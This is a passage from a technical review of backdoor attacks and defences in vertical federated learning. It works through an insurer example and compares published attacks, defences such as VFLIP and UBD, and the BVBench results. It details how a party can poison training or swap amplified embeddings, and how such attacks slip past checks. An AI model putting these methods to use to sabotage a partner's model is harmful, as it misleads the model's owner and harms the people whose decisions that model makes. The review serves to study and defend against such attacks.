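Xuan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows one sample of the target class and finds others by comparing gradients. If the attacker only added the trigger to its share of those samples, there would be little gradient for learning the trigger, because an accepted applicant in the linear example already scores $2 + 2 = 4$. The attacker therefore first replaces its share of each sample with its share of another, picked at random from the same batch, and then adds the trigger. If the replacement comes from a bad risk, the score falls to $2 - 2 = 0$.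 Training can raise the score again by giving the trigger a positive contribution, and a contribution of 4 restores the original score. A refused applicant who carries the trigger would then score $-2 - 2 + 4 = 0$, right at the threshold for acceptance.

In their tests, two parties each held half of an image or a film review, or different tissue images from the same patient. The trigger was a small white square in the images and an inserted word in the reviews, and the attacker poisoned 1% of all training samples. They compared the attack with gradient replacement, the 2020 method that reuses the gradient of one known sample.

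| Dataset | ASR without replacing features | ASR with replaced features | ASR of gradient replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46% | 95% | 44% |
| ImageNet photographs | 44% | 93% | 19% |
| Breast tissue images | 88% | 99% | 99% |
| Film reviews | 63% | 99% | 52% |

Main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 81.0% to 80.7%. Poisoning more samples did not strengthen the attack, and on ImageNet the ASR fell once the attacker poisoned more than 3% of them. Xuan and colleagues explain that the attacker's features then become so unreliable that the top model gives more weight to the other party's. A deeper top model also weakened the attack on both photo datasets, apparently because it made the labels harder to infer from the gradients.

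Two different attacks from the same year are called BadVFL, one by Xuan and colleagues and the other by Naseri and colleagues, and later papers use the name for either. The attack by Naseri and colleagues is the two-phase one that appeared earlier in connection with label inference. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a "BadVFL" baseline that compares gradients and stamps a white square, so the baseline appears to be the version by Xuan and colleagues.

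In the trigger phase of their attack, Naseri and colleagues choose the trigger's position separately for each image. The attacker computes a saliency map, which shows how sensitive the loss is to each pixel, and places the trigger in the 5 × 5 window with the highest average saliency. On CIFAR-10 this gave an ASR of 85%, compared with 62% for a random position. For advertising records, the attacker instead set half of its numerical features to a fixed value outside their usual range and reached an ASR of 79%.

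Poisoning more of the target class strengthened the attack but reduced main-task accuracy, which was 81% on CIFAR-10 without an attack:

| Share of target class poisoned | ASR | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 81% |
| 5% | 72% | 80% |
| 10% | 85% | 77% |
| 50% | 93% | 70% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so 10% of one class is 1% of all samples, or 500 images, the same number that Xuan and colleagues poisoned. With 500 poisoned images, the attack by Naseri and colleagues had a lower ASR and reduced accuracy by four points, compared with 0.3 for the attack by Xuan and colleagues. Some of this loss is inherent to the attack, which works by making two classes harder to tell apart.

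The attack succeeds more often when the source and target classes are similar. With dogs as the source and cats as the target, poisoning 5% of the target class gave an ASR of 84%, compared with 72% for a randomly chosen pair. In the linear model, the honest party's half of a dog picture raises the "dog" score only slightly more than the "cat" score, so the trigger has a smaller difference to overcome. A model also mistakes some dogs for cats without any trigger, so part of the 84% may not be due to the attack.

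With ten parties, one attacker still reached an ASR of 77%. Naseri and colleagues conclude that adding parties doesn't reduce ASR, though elsewhere in the paper they write that the attack becomes less effective as parties are added. They also made the attack easier in these tests by doubling the poisoned share to 20% and using the most similar pair of classes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of having more honest parties.

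### Shifting the embedding directly

VILLAIN (Bai, Chen and colleagues, USENIX Security 2023) uses an embedding trigger. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a strip pattern of two positive values followed by two negative ones. Liu, Lou and colleagues also list VILLAIN among the attacks that increase the attacker's learning rate, which makes the joint model depend more on the attacker's features. In the linear model, this corresponds to a larger $v_A$. Lee and colleagues point out that VILLAIN's label inference needs well-trained bottom and top models, so the attacker has to wait before starting.

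Two papers used VILLAIN as a baseline for their own attacks. Liu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 98.7% on handwritten digits in a two-party test and 1.9% with four passive parties. The active party in their set-up has labels but no features, so the attacker in the two-party test would have supplied all the features, with no honest embedding to outweigh. Lee and colleagues gave the attacker five of ten clients and measured success rates of 53.3% on digits and 67.1% on CIFAR-10.

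The linear model predicts this order. The attacker faces no opposition in the first test and three honest parties in the second, while the third has equal numbers of attackers and honest parties. But researchers proposing competing attacks had little incentive to tune VILLAIN well, and Lee and colleagues had to adapt it for several attackers, so the exact figures are weak evidence of its best performance.

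### Attackers who cooperate

Lee and colleagues designed an attack for federations of many devices, such as sensors or drones, in which an adversary has captured several devices. Before training begins, the captured devices exchange their shares of the features with their neighbours. Each then infers labels from the combined features, and they vote on which samples belong to the target class. Unlike the attacks above, this one does not use gradients from the active party to find labels.

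During training, the attackers replace their shares of the chosen samples with artificial ones and add the trigger. The artificial samples come from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data. The replacement has much the same purpose as the swapping by Xuan and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with five attackers among ten clients, the ASR was 97.7% with replacement and 12.1% without.

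The attackers can divide one large trigger among themselves according to which part of the image each holds, or each can add a small trigger of its own. The single large trigger gave steadier results. With small triggers, the ASR on digits averaged 73.7% and varied by more than 30 points between runs. Without the vote, the attackers marked different samples, so many poisoned samples carried only part of the pattern, and the ASR on digits fell to 0.2%.

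The trigger is a rectangle of ones with a cross of zeros, and the attackers multiply the ones by an intensity between 20 and 95, depending on the dataset. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they commonly do in such experiments, no photograph could contain this trigger. Although it is an input trigger, the attacker can make the signal as strong as it likes, which is the main advantage of an embedding trigger. The other parties never see the raw inputs, so they can't reject the out-of-range values.

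Lee and colleagues also divided a 32-pixel trigger among two, four or eight attackers, and the ASR generally rose with the number of attackers. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of cooperation from that of controlling more features. Under the linear model with ten equal parties, two attackers must each contribute four times the usual amount, while eight attackers need to contribute only a quarter of the usual amount each.

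Naseri and colleagues tried a smaller version, with two attackers among ten parties. Splitting a 5 × 5 trigger between them gave an ASR of 78.2%, compared with 77.1% for one attacker using the whole trigger. Main-task accuracy improved more, from 77.5% with one attacker to 80.3% with two, which they attribute to the smaller change in each attacker's data.

### Honest in training, malicious at inference

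The attack that Liu and colleagues published in February 2026 needs no trigger. The attacker follows the protocol throughout training and keeps a record of the embeddings that its bottom model produces. Before it attacks, it groups these embeddings by class with the help of a few labelled samples. One per class was enough in the main tests. It then takes the average embedding $\bar{h}_t$ of the group it believes to be the target class and sends

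$$\tilde{h} = \eta\,\bar{h}_t + \epsilon$$

in place of the real embedding. Here $\eta$ is an amplification factor, and $\epsilon$ is random noise that prevents the attacker from sending the same vector every time.

With one attacker and three honest passive parties, the factor must be above 3 under the linear model. Liu and colleagues found that the ASR mostly levelled off once the factor was somewhat above 3, and they recommend a factor slightly larger than the ratio of honest to malicious parties. The ASR typically fell sharply once the factor was more than twice that ratio. If the top model were linear and the attacker's vector favoured the target class, a larger factor would only help. So either the top model responds differently to such large values, or the average embedding, which includes wrongly grouped samples, favours another class.

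They also varied the number of passive parties. The table gives the share of swapped samples that the model assigned to the target class, for handwritten digits and for CINIC-10, a larger collection of small photographs in ten classes. Where a row lists two party counts, the first is for the digits.

| Passive parties | Digits: ASR | CINIC-10: ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 97% | 94% |
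| 4 | 94% | 92% |
| 7 or 8 | 84% | 78% |
| 14 or 16 | 78% | 75% |
| 28 or 32 | 71% | 54% |

The first row's result is expected, because the attacker supplied all of the top model's input. The later rows show that amplification makes up for most of the dilution, but the results varied by up to 18 points around these averages. Elsewhere, the paper gives 88.5% for what appears to be the same four-party test on CINIC-10, so small differences mean little.

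An attacker who wants to redirect a whole class would do much worse than the table suggests. On CIFAR-10 with four passive parties, the attack succeeded on 84% of the source-class samples that the attacker swapped, but the attacker inferred only about 21% of labels correctly. An attacker that recognises one source sample in five would redirect about 17% of the class and also swap many samples from other classes by mistake. The wearables firm wouldn't need to infer labels to get one applicant accepted, because it already knows whose embedding to swap.

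Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who deviates slightly from honest training by changing its own learning rate. The attack worked much better when the attacker's bottom model learned faster than the other parties' models. On CIFAR-10, the ASR after ten passes over the data was 51% when every party used a learning rate of 0.01. It was 98% when the attacker alone raised its rate to 1, and 2.5% when the attacker used 0.01 and the others used 1.

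Swapping embeddings at inference predates this attack. In *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues describe a replay attack in which the attacker saves embeddings from samples that the model confidently assigned to the target class, then later sends one in place of another sample's embedding. The wearables firm would save the embedding of an applicant whom the insurer readily accepted and send it for a different applicant. In their generation attack, the attacker starts from a neutral vector, changes one value at a time, and uses the model's predicted probabilities to find which changes make the target class more likely. Both attacks need access to those probabilities, or enough labelled samples to train a substitute model.

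Qiu and colleagues add an optional poisoning phase. During training, the attacker adds a fixed vector of random noise to the embeddings of samples it knows to be in the target class, so that the top model learns to associate the noise with that class. With this phase, an attacker holding 10% of the features reached an ASR of nearly 90% on a two-class task.

### Whether an attack without a trigger is a backdoor

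Liu and colleagues call their attack a backdoor because it has the same effect as one. The model classifies samples correctly when it receives honest embeddings and gives the attacker's chosen answer when it receives malicious ones. But this is true of any model that depends on what a party reports, so the same reasoning would count a bank as using a backdoor if it overstated a customer's balance to get a loan approved.

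If a backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns in training, the 2026 attack is closer to an adversarial example than to a backdoor. The attacker changes nothing in training, so the insurer gets the same model it would have had with an honest partner. The replay and generation attacks are also closer to adversarial examples when the attacker skips the poisoning phase. With that phase, they do use a backdoor, because the top model learns to associate the noise with the target class.

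Embedding triggers raise the same doubt as optimised triggers in horizontal learning, because a large enough vector can change a prediction without any poisoning. Researchers would have to subtract the vector's success rate on a cleanly trained model from its rate on the poisoned model to measure what the poisoning adds, and for the 2026 attack the difference would be zero.

A passive party that can send any vector at inference may therefore have little reason to plant a backdoor. Poisoning training is still useful to an attacker whose features have little influence on the prediction, or who wants a trigger small enough to pass for an ordinary embedding. An attacker would also need to poison training if they want a customer to be able to activate the trigger through the raw data.

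## Vertical learning: defences, and tests on realistic data

Krum, FLAME and the other defences for horizontal learning compare updates to the same set of weights. In vertical learning, an insurer receives one vector about an applicant's health and another about the same person's activity. The fifth number in one vector doesn't correspond to the fifth number in the other, so a median of the two vectors or a distance between them would be meaningless. Cho, Han and colleagues (2024), in *VFLIP*, give this as one reason horizontal defences don't carry over. The other is that a passive party can put a trigger directly into an embedding at inference, after training has ended.

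A server in horizontal learning can also leave a suspicious client out of a round and continue training, but the insurer's top model needs the wearables firm's embedding for every prediction. Even if the insurer knows that the firm cheated on one application, it lacks a prediction for that applicant. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that a defence should restore the correct prediction as well as raise an alarm. They measure this as utility recovery, or how well the defended model classifies inputs that carry the trigger.

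### Making gradients less informative

Two of the simplest defences change the gradients that the active party sends back. Gradient noise clips each gradient to a maximum length, much as norm clipping does with updates in horizontal learning, and adds random numbers to it. Gradient pruning, or sparsification, sets all but the largest entries to zero. Both make it harder for a passive party to work out labels, so they should help most against attackers who don't yet have any.

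Cho and colleagues' tests with noisy gradients fit this. They split CIFAR-10 images among four parties, one of them malicious, and ran VILLAIN, the attack that adds a strip pattern to the embedding. When the attacker had to infer labels, noise cut the ASR from 87% to 20%. When the attacker knew the labels of the training samples, noise cut the ASR only from 100% to 64%. Noise had no effect on the attack by Xuan and colleagues when the attacker knew the labels.

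Noise strong enough to hide labels can also make the model much less accurate. In their 2021 study of encrypted training, Liu and colleagues tested noise against gradient inversion on CIFAR-10. It cut the attacker's label accuracy from 89% to 14%, but it also cut main-task accuracy from 82% to 47%. Pruning did worse, with the attacker still recovering 87% of the labels while main-task accuracy was only 18%.

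### Training on disguised labels

The same paper proposes a confusional autoencoder, which lets the active party train on fake labels and translate the predictions back afterwards. An encoder turns each true label $y$ into a fake one $\tilde{y}$, and a decoder turns it back into $\hat{y}$. The active party trains both beforehand on randomly generated labels, minimising

$$L = \text{CE}(y, \hat{y}) - \lambda_1 \text{CE}(y, \tilde{y}) - \lambda_2 \, \text{Entropy}(\tilde{y})$$

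where CE is the cross-entropy. The first term makes the decoder recover the true label, the second keeps the fake label away from the true one, and the third spreads the fake label over several classes.

Without the third term, the encoder could swap one class for another. The insurer would then train on "class 3" wherever the true label was "class 1", and an attacker who knew one customer's true class could identify everyone else in that class. With the term included, the encoder might instead turn class 1 into $(0.1, 0.5, 0.4)$, so the minus sign in the gradient no longer marks a single class.

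On CIFAR-10, this defence reduced the accuracy of reading labels from individual gradients from 100% to at most 0.1%, while main-task accuracy stayed between 81% and 83%. Because the class the attacker reads off is almost never the right one, the attacker can still rule out one of the ten classes. If accuracy were this low in a two-class task, an attacker could get nearly every label right by reversing its guesses, so the fake labels there need to be split almost evenly between the two classes.

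The autoencoder gives little protection against an attacker who has labelled samples. Model completion, which fine-tunes a classifier on such samples, still recovered between 64% and 66% of labels, compared with 70% without a defence. Combining the autoencoder with gradients rounded to a few levels reduced that to 28%, but also lowered main-task accuracy by seven points.

Liu and colleagues also tested it against gradient replacement, in which the attacker reuses the gradient of a sample it knows to be in the target class. Swapping classes doesn't stop this attack, because the known sample and the triggered ones undergo the same swap. Spreading the fake labels does weaken the attack, and more spreading weakens it further. But more spreading also makes gradient inversion more effective, because a more spread-out label is more likely to resemble the true one. The active party therefore has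 to choose which of the two attacks to defend against more strongly. The tests of both attacks used a top model with no weights of its own.

### Limiting what one embedding can do

In the simplest form of embedding normalisation, the active party rescales every embedding vector that the passive parties send to the same length, so that no party gains influence by sending a larger one. Zhao and colleagues take this defence from Qiu and colleagues, who also proposed the replay attack.

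In the linear model with two equal parties, a good risk's embedding only brings a bad risk's score to a tie. To push the score past a tie, the firm would have to amplify the embedding, which normalisation prevents. But if the firm's features matter even slightly more than the hospital's, an embedding of ordinary size is enough.

Embedding dropout randomly zeroes parts of the embeddings during training, so the top model can't depend too heavily on any one part, including the part where an attacker puts its trigger. The top model may also learn less from features that only one party has.

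### Checking one party against the others

VFLIP, the defence by Cho and colleagues, uses the fact that all the embeddings describe the same person. An attacker trains its trigger only on samples of the target class, so at inference the trigger appears next to honest embeddings that it never accompanied before. VFLIP looks for that mismatch:

1. After training, the active party collects the embeddings from the last pass over the data and trains a masked autoencoder on them. This network learns to fill in one party's embedding, sometimes from all the others and sometimes from just one.
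2. At inference, the active party predicts each party's embedding $h_i$ from every other party's embedding $h_j$ separately. The anomaly score is the error, $s_{j \to i} = \| \hat{h}_{j \to i} - h_i \|$.
3. A score above $\mu_i + \rho\,\sigma_i$ counts as a vote against party $i$. Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in training, and $\rho$ is 2 or 2.5.
4. If more than half of $N$ parties' worth of votes go against an embedding, the active party removes it. The autoencoder then rebuilds all the embeddings from what remains, and the top model classifies the result.

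Cho and colleagues report that VFLIP lowered the ASR from 84.4% to 7.6% on average, over five datasets, two attacks and four parties. Clean accuracy fell by about 2% to 3%. With eight parties, three of them malicious, the ASR stayed below 18%. They also tested VFLIP against an attacker who knows about it and puts triggers on samples of other classes in the last pass, so that the autoencoder learns to treat the triggers as normal. This weakened the top model's link between trigger and target class faster than it reduced the autoencoder's ability to detect triggers.

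The voting rule needs more than two parties, though. With $N = 2$, each embedding can get at most one vote, and removal requires more than one, so VFLIP as published would never remove anything. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because if the hospital's and the firm's embeddings disagree, each looks wrong when predicted from the other, and the insurer can't tell which party cheated. *Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* describes the two-party setup as one of the most common in industry.

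Real partners' data is also harder to cross-check, because the more new information a party contributes, the less the others' data can be used to verify it. Half of a photograph of a horse can be used to predict much of the other half. A step count is much less useful for predicting a cholesterol level, and the insurer wants both because neither can replace the other.

VFLMonitor also works at inference, but it detects a malicious party by comparing the $k$ highest-ranked classes for each party. Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of $k$ strongly affects how many attacks it catches and how many honest samples it flags, and that the best value differs between datasets. If agreement means that two lists share a class, the number of classes could explain this difference. Two lists of $k$ classes out of $C$ must overlap whenever $2k > C$, so a value that suits ten classes could be useless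 for three.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Universal Backdoor Defense, or UBD, tries to remove the backdoor from the top model once training is over. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning*, have the active party treat each class in turn as the possible target. It takes the training samples of that class that the model classifies correctly and sorts their embeddings into two clusters. The smaller cluster, $S$, is the suspect one, since an attacker usually poisons only a small share. The estimated trigger is the difference between its average and the average of some clean samples $V$ of the same class:

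$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} H_i - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{j \in V} H_j$$

The active party adds each $\hat{\delta}$ to clean samples from the other classes and counts how many are then classified as the suspected class. It takes the class with the highest count as the target, then fine-tunes the top model to predict the correct class with or without $\hat{\delta}$.

In two-party tests, this cut VILLAIN's ASR from nearly 100% to between 0% and 6% on four datasets. On CINIC-10 it did so even though the clustering found only 53% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 44% of the clean ones. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from the estimated trigger and how much from retraining the top model on clean data. The estimate also suits VILLAIN particularly well because VILLAIN adds nearly the same pattern every time. A trigger that changes from sample to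 sample would partly average out.

UBD needs clean samples amounting to 5% of the training set. The insurer can check their labels, but the embeddings come from the firm that may be cheating. Zhao and colleagues object that every defence designed for vertical learning relies on clean reference embeddings in some way. This objection applies more to UBD than to VFLIP, which trains its autoencoder on the poisoned data and assumes only that the trigger is confined to the target class.

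*General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes general backdoor detection (GBD), which flags suspicious samples at inference. GBD computes two scores for each sample, class activation probability and class activation contribution. The scores use the link between triggered samples and the target class, and the different way the model responds to triggered samples. FILTER works in the later stages of training. One filter examines the embeddings and the other examines the loss, and the active party removes the samples they flag. Hu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *FILTER*, report large reductions in ASR against four attacks by parties who know the labels. A filter on training data can't affect a party that trains honestly and swaps embeddings afterwards.

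### Nine attacks under the same conditions

Nearly all of these results come from the people who designed the defence, each with a different network and optimiser and mostly on photographs that they cut up themselves. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, BVBench, to put nine attacks and eight defences through the same tests. They used CIFAR-10 as a reference and five datasets whose features divide naturally between parties:

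| Dataset | Kind of data | Parties | Classes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Images | 16 | 4 | 3,927 |
| KUHAR | Tables of human activity | 2 | 18 | 20,750 |
| PTB-XL | Heart recordings and tables | 3 | 5 | 16,244 |
| Vehicle | Tables | 2 | 3 | 78,823 |
| NUS-WIDE | Tables | 5 | 2 | 269,648 |

Every run used 50 passes over the data, the same optimiser and learning rate, and a two-layer top model. Zhao and colleagues took the settings for each attack and defence from its original paper, and reused the CIFAR-10 settings for datasets that paper didn't cover. They tested only neural networks and tasks with one label per sample, so the results don't extend to the decision trees that some vertical systems use.

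Two of their measures differ from the usual ones. The first is macro-F1, which they report instead of accuracy. It scores each class separately, counting both missed samples and false alarms, and then averages the scores. A model that often misclassifies rare classes therefore scores badly even if it gets most samples right.

Their ASR also averages over classes, and it includes triggered samples that belong to the target class anyway. This gives it a high floor. Suppose the trigger has no effect, so that a sample of class $c$ gets the answer $t$ with the same probability $P(t \mid c)$ whatever the attacker's target is. Averaging over all $C$ possible targets gives

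$$\frac{1}{C} \sum_{t} \left( \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c} P(t \mid c) \right) = \frac{1}{C^2} \sum_{c} 1 = \frac{1}{C}$$

because each sample gets exactly one answer. An attack that does nothing scores 50% on a two-class task and 33% on a three-class task, however good or bad the model is.

Four of the attacks appeared in the previous section: VILLAIN, the two called BadVFL, and HijackVFL, the poisoning attack by Qiu and colleagues. BackSplitVFL, LMP and PMP also put triggers in the embedding, while LFBA and BAEVFL put them in the input. The table gives the average ASR over all target classes.

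| Attack | Trigger in | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No effect* | | *10%* | *25%* | *6%* | *20%* | *33%* | *50%* |
| BackSplitVFL | Embedding | 88% | 100% | 72% | 99% | 88% | 82% |
| LMP | Embedding | 92% | 69% | 36% | 58% | 96% | 100% |
| PMP | Embedding | 50% | 30% | 42% | 33% | 91% | 94% |
| HijackVFL | Embedding | 64% | 39% | 8% | 29% | 90% | 96% |
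| VILLAIN | Embedding | 10% | 15% | 0% | 26% | 41% | 55% |
| BadVFL (Xuan) | Input | 57% | 26% | 7% | 74% | 93% | 99% |
| LFBA | Input | 26% | 21% | 8% | 78% | 95% | 98% |
| BAEVFL | Input | 68% | 28% | 6% | 28% | 33% | 70% |
| BadVFL (Naseri) | Input | 15% | 8% | 5% | 20% | 37% | 50% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that no attack is consistently strong, and most of the table supports this. Xuan and colleagues' attack ranges from 7% to 99%. Different floors don't fully explain that range, because the attack achieves about 1% of the possible gain over the floor on KUHAR and 98% on NUS-WIDE. Naseri and colleagues' 50% on NUS-WIDE is no better than the floor. But BackSplitVFL is well above the floor on all six datasets. It reduced clean macro-F1 most on Satellite, from 67% to 57%.

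The BVBench results for VILLAIN are suspicious. The attack was at chance level on CIFAR-10, where Chen and colleagues and Cho and colleagues both reported success rates close to 100% under favourable conditions, and it lowered the clean score on KUHAR from 63% to 12%. VILLAIN raises the attacker's learning rate, and a rate chosen for one optimiser may well disrupt training under another. If so, an attacking firm that noticed the damage would use a lower rate, and the benchmark understates what VILLAIN can do.

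Dilution should be strongest on Satellite, which has sixteen parties, and only BackSplitVFL and LMP did very well there. Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of parties on this dataset and found that embedding triggers outperformed input triggers whether the attacker supplied half of the top model's input or a sixteenth. They suggest that an input trigger weakens as it passes through the bottom model.

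### Majority classes, bad labels and unlucky epochs

On Satellite, nearly all the attacks worked best when the target was the most common class. The effect was stronger when the attacker tried to plant a trigger for every class at once, where BackSplitVFL reached 100% success for the majority class and failed for all the others. Part of this effect doesn't depend on the backdoor, because an uncertain model tends to predict the most common class. Either way, if the insurer accepts most people, "accept" is the easier target for the wearables firm.

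LFBA's success can depend heavily on label quality. On Vehicle, lowering label quality by 20% could cut the ASR by more than 25%. On Satellite, the attack failed even with perfect labels. LFBA's own label inference worked well on Vehicle but badly on Satellite and PTB-XL. Its average ASR on PTB-XL was still 78%, so poor labels don't always stop the attack.

An attack's score may also depend on when training stops. With BAEVFL on Vehicle, the ASR dropped from 100% to 0% within two epochs (passes over the data) and was back at 100% two epochs later. Its average in the table is 33.33%, exactly the floor. Possibly the trigger sends everything to a single class, regardless of the attacker's chosen target, and this class changes from one epoch to the next. That would disrupt the model but would not be a usable backdoor. Researchers who report only the last or best epoch would miss these swings.

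### Would a passive party know the task?

Zhao and colleagues go further, saying that no existing attack is feasible under realistic conditions. They assume that a passive party knows nothing about the task, not even the number of classes or what they mean. All nine attacks need more than this, such as one labelled sample of the target class.

In *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) claim that their attack, LFBA, needs no task labels because the gradients already reflect them. Zhao and colleagues count LFBA among the attacks that need a sample whose class is known, because an attacker can tie a trigger to a group of customers with similar gradients but can't tell which class the group is without such a sample. The two papers are therefore partly discussing different tasks.

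Complete ignorance seems too strong an assumption for the insurer's case. The wearables firm signed a contract with an insurance company and receives lists of people who have just applied for a policy, so it can guess that the model decides whom to accept or what to charge. European data-protection law requires a stated purpose for processing personal data, so the firm would normally be told at least that much officially. An employee of the firm who holds a policy with the insurer knows their own label. A firm that itself lends money also has a fair idea which of its customers a bank would consider a bad risk.

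Ignorance is more plausible when a platform stands between the parties, or when the active party uses its own categories, such as a marketing department's customer segments. Even then, Zhao and colleagues describe a workaround in which the attacker would group the samples without naming the groups, plant a separate trigger for each group, and, after deployment, try each trigger to see what it does. No existing attack does this well, partly because several triggers interfere with each other. The attacker would also need to see the model's response, and a firm might manage this by following what happens to a few applicants it knows.

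### Effective attacks are conspicuous, by one measure

Most attackers in BVBench gave themselves away by the size of their embeddings. Zhao and colleagues take the largest absolute value in an embedding and compare it with the same party's training embeddings. If $F$ is the share of training embeddings with a smaller maximum, the stealthiness score is

$$S = \min\big(1,\; 2(1 - F)\big)$$

An embedding of typical size scores 1, and one larger than 99% of the training embeddings scores 0.02. The area under the ROC curve measures how well this score separates triggered from clean samples. It is the probability that a random triggered sample looks more suspicious than a random clean one. It was close to 1.0 for effective attacks and about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks with an ASR below 20%, not far from the 0.5 expected by chance. The test works almost as well without the true classes, which the active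 party wouldn't know at inference.

BackSplitVFL keeps its embeddings within the largest size seen in clean data. This doesn't hide them, because almost no clean embedding is that large.

However, the attackers in these tests weren't trying to pass this check, and a check on size can't catch an attacker who sends another customer's genuine embedding. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing defences detected tampering at inference hardly better than guessing. The attack it tested lowers accuracy by 34% on average and has no target class. Liu and colleagues found that the defences they tried made little difference to their 2026 trigger-free attack, in which the attacker amplifies an average embedding. A check on size ought to detect this in a federation of sixteen parties, but with two parties the attacker hardly has to amplify the embedding.

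### What the defences achieved

For the defences, Zhao and colleagues averaged over all nine attacks and all target classes. This is the remaining ASR:

| Defence | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trigger without effect* | *25%* | *6%* | *20%* | *33%* | *50%* |
| None | 37% | 20% | 49% | 74% | 83% |
| Gradient noise | 34% | 16% | 24% | 57% | 54% |
| Gradient pruning | 35% | 20% | 39% | 67% | 79% |
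| Embedding normalisation | 33% | 14% | 48% | 74% | 54% |
| Embedding dropout | 36% | 17% | 45% | 75% | 78% |
| VFLIP | 31% | 6% | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| VFLMonitor | 31% | 7% | 25% | 29% | 60% |
| UBD | 36% | 22% | 50% | 72% | 72% |
| GBD | 21% | 15% | 30% | 38% | 72% |

On KUHAR, VFLIP lowered the ASR more than any other defence, from 20.48% to 6.18%, but it also lowered the clean macro-F1 from 62.81% to 0.31%. With 18 equally common classes, a model that put every sample in the same class would score about 0.6%.

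VFLIP probably made the model give nearly the same answer for every input. On NUS-WIDE, the ASR was exactly 50.00% and the macro-F1 was 41.94% both with and without the trigger, as expected if the model no longer responded to its input. On Satellite, VFLIP pushed the ASR below 10% for three of the four classes and raised it for the majority class, which also fits a model that nearly always predicts the majority class.

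It is unclear whether this result comes from VFLIP itself or from how it was tested. Cho and colleagues' version kept about 80% accuracy on a different task from NUS-WIDE, with four parties. Zhao and colleagues report that VFLIP detected attacks well on Vehicle, which has two parties. The original voting rule would never flag anything with two parties, so they must have changed it. The real features may be too independent for the autoencoder to reconstruct, or the autoencoder may have trained badly with settings meant for other data. Finding out would require repeating the test.

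The next table gives macro-F1 on clean samples, followed by macro-F1 on triggered samples, which is the utility recovery.

| Defence | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 / 48 | 63 / 27 | 42 / 28 | 84 / 36 | 78 / 49 |
| Gradient noise | 41 / 32 | 41 / 22 | 14 / 13 | 83 / 54 | 76 / 72 |
| Gradient pruning | 60 / 48 | 59 / 27 | 36 / 28 | 85 / 40 | 79 / 53 |
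| Embedding normalisation | 55 / 45 | 58 / 37 | 43 / 30 | 85 / 43 | 77 / 68 |
| Embedding dropout | 68 / 49 | 27 / 18 | 47 / 35 | 85 / 42 | 79 / 55 |
| VFLIP | 19 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 7 | 22 / 21 | 42 / 42 |
| VFLMonitor | 56 / 50 | 26 / 16 | 25 / 19 | 63 / 32 | 77 / 73 |
| UBD | 66 / 42 | 51 / 28 | 40 / 24 | 83 / 32 | 77 / 59 |
| GBD | 61 / 43 | 60 / 26 | 41 / 26 | 81 / 32 | 74 / 48 |

Recovery of the correct label for triggered samples is poor almost everywhere. On Vehicle, VFLMonitor brought the ASR below the floor, but accuracy on those samples was slightly lower with it (32) than with no defence (36).

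NUS-WIDE is the exception. VFLMonitor, gradient noise and normalisation all brought accuracy on triggered samples to within nine points of accuracy on clean ones. Recovery may be easier here because there are only two classes, so a model that no longer predicts the attacker's class must predict the other one. The clear advantage that Zhao and colleagues see for defences designed for vertical learning holds for the ASR, but on three of the five datasets a generic defence gave the best recovery.

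None of the defences worked well against several attackers. When two parties worked towards the same target on NUS-WIDE, the ASR stayed close to its level without a defence.

An insurer could accept poor recovery if it can pass doubtful applications to a human underwriter. It would then mainly need a detector that doesn't flag honest applicants, and GBD comes closest. GBD lowered clean macro-F1 by between one and four points and brought the ASR near the floor on Satellite and Vehicle, though not on NUS-WIDE. Normalisation did well on NUS-WIDE, so the two might complement each other, but BVBench didn't test them together.

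## Transfer learning: what a frozen feature extractor prevents

When the ten hospitals train only a head on a frozen, pretrained feature extractor, a malicious hospital can still stamp the white square on its scans and relabel them. But it can't train the extractor to detect the square, so the head can only use whatever trace the square already leaves in the embedding.

In the 2024 preprint of *Let's focus*, Arazzi and colleagues predicted that a model with a frozen extractor would discard any feature new to it. A small calculation shows why this is roughly right and where it is overstated.

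### One training step on a stamped scan

Let $\phi(x)$ be the embedding that the frozen extractor computes for a scan $x$. In the simplest case the head is a single linear layer, which gives class $c$ the logit $z_c(x) = w_c \cdot \phi(x)$. The malicious hospital trains on a stamped scan $\tilde{x}$ with the target label $t$. If the model currently gives that label the probability $p_t$, one step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss changes the target class's weights by

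$$\Delta w_t = \eta\,(1 - p_t)\,\phi(\tilde{x})$$

and so changes the target logit of any other scan $x$ by

$$\Delta z_t(x) = \eta\,(1 - p_t)\;\phi(x) \cdot \phi(\tilde{x})$$

The factor $\eta\,(1-p_t)$ is the same for every scan, so the effect on a clean scan depends only on how closely its embedding matches the stamped scan's.

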